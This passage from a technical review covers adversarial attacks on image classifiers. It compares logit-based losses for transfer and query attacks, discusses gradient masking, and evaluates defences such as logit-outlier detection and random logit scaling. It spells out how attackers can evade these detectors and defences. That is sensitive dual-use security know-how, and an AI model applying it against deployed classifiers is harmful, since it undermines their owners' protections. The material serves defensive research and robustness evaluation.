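| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.52% | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.10% |
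| TRADES | 74.57% | 44.14% | 43.92% | 42.27% |
| ConjMask | 85.27% | 77.55% | 77.02% | 1.28% |
| ConjMask with logit penalty | 87.64% | 62.71% | 36.92% | 43.29% |

ConjMask alone adds almost no robustness, because DLR finds adversarial examples for nearly every image. Zhang and colleagues see the gap between the cross-entropy and DLR results as evidence that robustness has several separate channels. They also note that the finished model contains no mechanism for obfuscating gradients. But a network can learn to mask its gradients without one, as the undefended ballot classifiers did. A saturated softmax would explain the gap, and dividing the logits by a constant before running the cross-entropy attack would test that explanation.

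With the penalty, accuracy under DLR rises to 43.29%. Smaller logits alone cannot explain the rise, because DLR does not depend on their scale. The penalty must have moved the decision boundaries or changed the shape of the logits in a way that hinders the search.

Other figures suggest that at least part of the gain comes from making adversarial examples harder to find. PGD and Auto-PGD both used cross-entropy, but their results now differ by 26 points, compared with less than one point for TRADES and for ConjMask alone. Penalizing variance also pushes the logits together, much as label smoothing does. Ma and colleagues found that label smoothing can raise robust accuracy under PGD without making a model more robust.

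The two Auto-PGD results do not establish that the model has any robustness. An image is robust only if it survives both attacks, and the share of images that do could be anywhere from zero to 36.92%. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks as stress tests and do not claim a full AutoAttack evaluation. Counting the images that survive both attacks would be an easy first check, and targeted DLR and a gradient-free attack would come next.

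The evidence that the penalty fixes the problem is weaker for the other two architectures. For ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, the penalty raised the lowest of the three attack results only from 13.96% to 14.59%, compared with 32.46% for TRADES. For EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network, it raised the lowest result from 0.20% to 21.89%, compared with 28.05% for TRADES.

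## Does the loss help when the attacker cannot compute the model's gradients?

An attacker who cannot compute a model's gradients can still attack it in two ways. In a transfer attack, they make an adversarial example on their own model, the surrogate, and try it on the target model. In a query attack, they send changed inputs to the target and use the scores it returns. Losses on the logits have often beaten cross-entropy in both settings, although the size of the advantage depends heavily on the models.

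### Why a larger lead transfers better

An adversarial example that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may fail on another model with a slightly different boundary. Suppose the surrogate is the linear classifier from the earlier sections, with logits 2x_1, 2x_2 and −x_2 for classes A, B and C, and the other model adds 0.3 to A's logit. The attacker starts at (1, 0.5), which belongs to A, and wants B. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's attack stops at (0.75, 0.75), where A and B tie on the surrogate. The other model's logits there are 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so it still predicts A. With κ = 0.4, the attack continues to (0.65, 0.85), where the other model's logits are 1.6 for A and 1.7 for B, so it predicts B. This requires a larger change to the input, with an l2 distance of 0.495 instead of 0.354.

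Carlini and Wagner tested transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. As they raised κ from 0, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose linearly, then levelled off near 100% at κ ≈ 20. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, transfer was harder but still reached 100% at κ = 40. They recommend this transfer test to anyone who proposes a defence, because it works even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

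A logit margin of 20 is very large for an ordinary MNIST network. In the one Carlini and Wagner measured, the absolute values of all ten logits added up to only 5.8 on average. The test also set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it does not show how well examples with a high κ transfer when the attacker may change the image only slightly.

### Why cross-entropy stops pushing

A targeted transfer attack is harder, because the second model must also output the chosen label t. Attackers usually fix the budget and keep raising the score of t long after the surrogate has changed its label.

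Cross-entropy is poorly suited to this because its gradient weights, which add up to 1 − p_t, shrink as the target logit's lead over the others grows. With two classes, their sum is 0.0025 when the lead is 6, 0.00005 when it is 10 and 0.000000002 when it is 20. The single-logit loss keeps a weight of 1 however large the lead is.

*Logit Margin Matters* tracked the logits during attacks on a ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly and then levelled off at around 10, after which further steps lowered all the leading logits together. The paper attributes this to the vanishing gradient, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the attack takes sign steps and a lead of 10 is too small for rounding to remove a term. Momentum may explain the rest, because it adds earlier gradients to the current one. Unless the attacker rescales each gradient first, the large ones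 from the first few steps outweigh the later ones.

### More steps and a different loss

Researchers long considered targeted transfer very difficult, and the best methods trained extra models for each target class. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) found that simple attacks could do surprisingly well without extra training or data. Zhao and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had missed this because they stopped their attacks after too few iterations. Their attack uses the single-logit loss and runs for 300 iterations.

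*Logit Margin Matters* repeated the comparison with their code on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, under an l∞ budget of 16/255. Every attack used momentum, randomly resized the image at each step and smoothed the gradient. The paper also tried a correction that divides the logits by a temperature T before computing cross-entropy. The table gives the percentage of images that a DenseNet-121 assigned to the target class. The first three result columns are for examples made on a ResNet-50, and the last is for examples made on a VGG-16.

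| Loss | ResNet-50, 20 steps | ResNet-50, 100 steps | ResNet-50, 300 steps | VGG-16, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 2 | 34.2 | 62.8 | 67.7 | 1.6 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 31.6 | 68.5 | 77.0 | 11.7 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 30.4 | 65.6 | 74.3 | 13.8 |
| Single-logit loss | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 13.9 |

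On the ResNet-50, the single-logit loss was 4 points ahead of cross-entropy after 20 steps and 29 points ahead after 300, which supports the claim that short attacks had hidden its advantage.

The temperature addresses a weakness of the single-logit loss, which also raises the logits of other wrong classes. Cross-entropy contains terms that push those logits down, and dividing the logits by T makes these terms shrink more slowly as the target's lead grows. With T = 5, the target's logit must lead by 50 instead of 10 before the weights on these terms sum to 0.00005.

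A very high temperature brings the single-logit loss back. All N classes then have a probability of about 1/N, and the gradient that raises the target's log-probability is approximately

(∇z_t − average of all ∇z_i) / T

The class weights in the last layer of an ImageNet network add up to nearly zero, so the average of the logit gradients is also close to zero, which leaves ∇z_t / T. Dividing by T does not change a sign step. In the experiment, T = 100 gave 72.3% after 300 steps with the ResNet-50 as the surrogate, close to the 71.8% of the single-logit loss. The best temperature lies between the extremes and depends on the surrogate. T = 5 was best for the ResNet-50 but clearly worse than the single-logit loss for the VGG-16.

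*Logit Margin Matters* also tested a version without a fixed T, which divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, as MIFPE does in white-box attacks. Its success rate was 76.5% with the ResNet-50 as surrogate, close to the best result, and 14.5% with the VGG-16, higher than any loss in the table. But it did badly when the model initially considered the target class very unlikely. For the lowest-ranked of 1,000 classes, it succeeded on 23.0% of images, compared with 7.0% for ordinary cross-entropy, 52.4% for the single-logit loss and 62.5% for T = 10.

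The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice among these losses. When the adversarial examples were made on an Inception-v3, none of the losses had a success rate above 3.3% on any of the three other models. The advantage of the correction also disappeared in a small test on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. Adversarial examples made on four networks together reached their target on 16 of 100 images with the single-logit loss, 15 with T = 5 and 12 with the gap-based version.

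The temperature also helped an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations. With ordinary cross-entropy, four other models assigned the generated images to the target class 76% of the time on average. With T = 5, the rate was 90%. The generator's original loss, which needed sample images of the target class, reached 80%.

Later work combines these losses with other methods. *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025) attacks classifiers of aerial and satellite images. It uses the single-logit loss because the softmax saturates, and adds a penalty on abrupt changes between pixels. But in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), adding a term that rewards similar internal features to the single-logit loss brought little improvement. The paper attributes this to the logit, which can grow without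 limit while the similarity term cannot, and so comes to dominate the sum.

A 2026 review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, suggests that a better loss improves transfer only to a limited extent. It finds that two methods that improve on the logit losses still transfer poorly without feature mixing, in which the attacker blends features of other images into the surrogate's calculations.

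### Very high logits can give an example away

Pushing the target's logit as high as possible can make an adversarial example easy to detect. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, attacked a ResNet-50 and recorded its highest logit at each step. The softmax probability reached almost 100% after a few steps and then barely changed, while the logit kept rising far beyond the values for real images.

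Their detector applies a standard test for outliers. For each class, the defender collects the logits of correctly classified training images and finds the quartiles Q_1 and Q_3, which bound the middle half of the values. An image is suspicious if its highest logit exceeds

Q_3 + k (Q_3 − Q_1)

For example, if the quartiles are 10 and 14 and k is 3, the threshold is 26. With k = 3, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of real images on each of five networks. A k between 2.2 and 4.9, depending on the network, was enough to avoid flagging any real images.

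Ozbulak and colleagues then generated up to 5,000 adversarial examples per dataset and looked for the highest logit an attacker could reach in each class. On average, 26% of the range from zero to that maximum lay above the threshold on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. They describe these figures as the approximate share of adversarial examples detected, but the figures are shares of a logit range, not of examples. For instance, if the threshold is 26 and the highest reachable logit is 104, the detector covers 75% of the range but misses every adversarial example with a logit of 20.

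Ozbulak and colleagues propose their detector only as a first check that takes little computation, and they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it can avoid it by capping the target's logit. Carlini and Wagner's loss already stops decreasing once the lead reaches κ, whereas the single-logit loss has no stopping point. The risk of detection is less clear for transfer attacks, because the defender sees the logits of their own model. Ozbulak and colleagues measured logits on the network under attack, and an example with an extreme logit on a surrogate may have an ordinary one on another model.

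### How a random search uses the margin

In a query attack, the attacker can use the margin without gradients through random search. They make a random change to the image, query the model for its scores and compute the margin. If the margin has fallen, they keep the change; otherwise they discard it. On the linear classifier at (1, 0.5), where the margin is 1, raising x_1 by 0.1 increases the margin to 1.2, so the attacker discards that change. Raising x_2 by 0.1 instead lowers it to 0.8, so the attacker keeps that change. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, works this way with randomly placed square patches that become smaller as the search proceeds.

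The loss determines which changes the attacker keeps. Suppose a change lowers the correct class's probability from 0.60 to 0.55 but also lowers the strongest rival's from 0.30 to 0.20, with the rest spread over many other classes. An attacker who uses cross-entropy keeps the change, because that loss depends only on the correct class's probability. The margin rises from 0.69 to 1.01, so an attacker who uses it rejects the change.

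Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call the problem with cross-entropy class drift. The probability taken from the correct class scatters over the wrong ones, and the search wanders between them. They ran Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50 for ImageNet, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and up to 15,000 queries:

| Loss | Images misclassified | Mean queries | Median queries |
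|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 2,601 | 335 |
| Cross-entropy, then a fixed target | 98.0% | 1,791 | 756 |
| Margin loss | 98.7% | 1,453 | 366 |

In the second row, the attacker runs the ordinary attack briefly, picks the wrong class with the highest probability and then raises that class's probability. This nearly closes the gap, although the attack still uses the softmax. The margin loss's advantage here therefore seems to come from targeting a particular wrong class, and saturation seems to matter little. The choice of class also affects the result. In a shorter run of 10,000 queries, targeting a random class cut the success rate from 81% to 53%, while targeting the strongest wrong class on the unaltered image raised it to 96%.

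The medians suggest that cross-entropy is just as fast on typical images but slower on a minority of difficult ones. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Tariolle and Yger describe a test of 100 images with one run each, which cannot produce a success rate of 98.7%. 74 successes out of 75 would, and their significance test for the margin loss covers 74 images, so the first and last rows may not cover the same images.

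The ResNet-50 was also unusual. On the four other undefended models, Square Attack with cross-entropy succeeded on all 100 images within 10,000 queries, so the margin loss could not raise the success rate. On two adversarially trained models, aiming at a fixed class made no significant difference. On the one that Tariolle and Yger examined in detail, the attack either succeeded within 100 queries or never succeeded for most images. They expect drift to matter less when there are fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000.

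The margin equals log(p_y / p_r), so an attacker who sees these two probabilities can compute it without the logits, unless the service has rounded them too heavily. The paper recommends its own method for attacks that see only probabilities because the margin loss needs the logits, but that reason holds only when the rounding is too heavy.

### A defence that multiplies the logits at random

A query attack depends on comparing scores, so a defender can disrupt it by making the scores unreliable. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits at every query by a new random number, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000.

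The label stays the same because multiplying the logits by a positive number m keeps them in the same order. For the picture of a cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, the probability of "cat" is 0.63 with m = 0.5 and 0.997 with m = 3, and the label is "cat" both times. The observed margin is m times the true margin of 2, so it is 1 in the first case and 6 in the second.

This can make a random search reject helpful changes and accept harmful ones. Suppose the true margin is 2 but the attacker, who saw a margin of 1, then tries a change that halves the true margin to 1. The change looks like progress only if the next m is below 1. The chance of that is about 5% if m ranges up to 10 and 0.05% if it ranges up to 1,000. One low score can therefore block the search for a long time if the attacker keeps comparing new scores with it. After a large m, even a harmful change can look like progress.

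Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence against several attacks, using 1,000 images per model and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the success rate of Square Attack under an l∞ budget of 0.05. The first three models classify CIFAR-10 and the last classifies ImageNet.

| Model | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 59.9% | 43.1% |
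| VGG-16 | 100% | 34.4% | 21.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |

The attack still succeeds on many images because m cannot change the sign of the margin, so an attacker who happens to cross the boundary immediately sees that the label is wrong. With the wider range, successful attacks on the ResNet-18 took only 92 queries on average, so the first large patches were probably enough to fool the model on most of these images. The exact rates in the table are uncertain. When Dashtbani and colleagues attacked the ResNet-18 on all 10,000 test images, the success rates were 69.3% and 53.0%, about ten points higher than on their random sample of 1,000.

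They also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and averages the scores from several queries before each decision. These are the success rates on the ResNet-18:

| Queries averaged per decision | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 42.5% |
| 25 | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| 100 | 74.1% | 73.2% |

Averaging works but requires many factors. With m between 0.5 and 10, the average of ten factors typically differs from its expected value by about 17%. The average of 100 factors still differs by about 5%, which is enough to hide small improvements.

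An attacker may not need to average. In Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the service returns the scaled logits and the attacker knows how the defence works. The DLR loss is a ratio of logit differences, so m cancels and a single query gives a score that m does not affect. If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can recover the same ratio from their logarithms, although a large m may round the probabilities to 1 and 0 and destroy the information. Dashtbani and colleagues did not test a loss of this kind, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who uses one.

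In the same paper, Dashtbani and colleagues tailored an attack to AAA, an earlier defence that adjusts the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls like a wave, which traps the search in false minima. When they made Square Attack reverse direction after ten consecutive failed attempts, its success rate on a ResNet-18 rose from 45.8% to 81.4%.

Random scaling does not change the decision boundaries, so it does not protect against transfer attacks or query attacks that use only the predicted label. It also makes the reported probabilities less trustworthy for honest users. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points with the narrower range and to 4.5 with the wider one.
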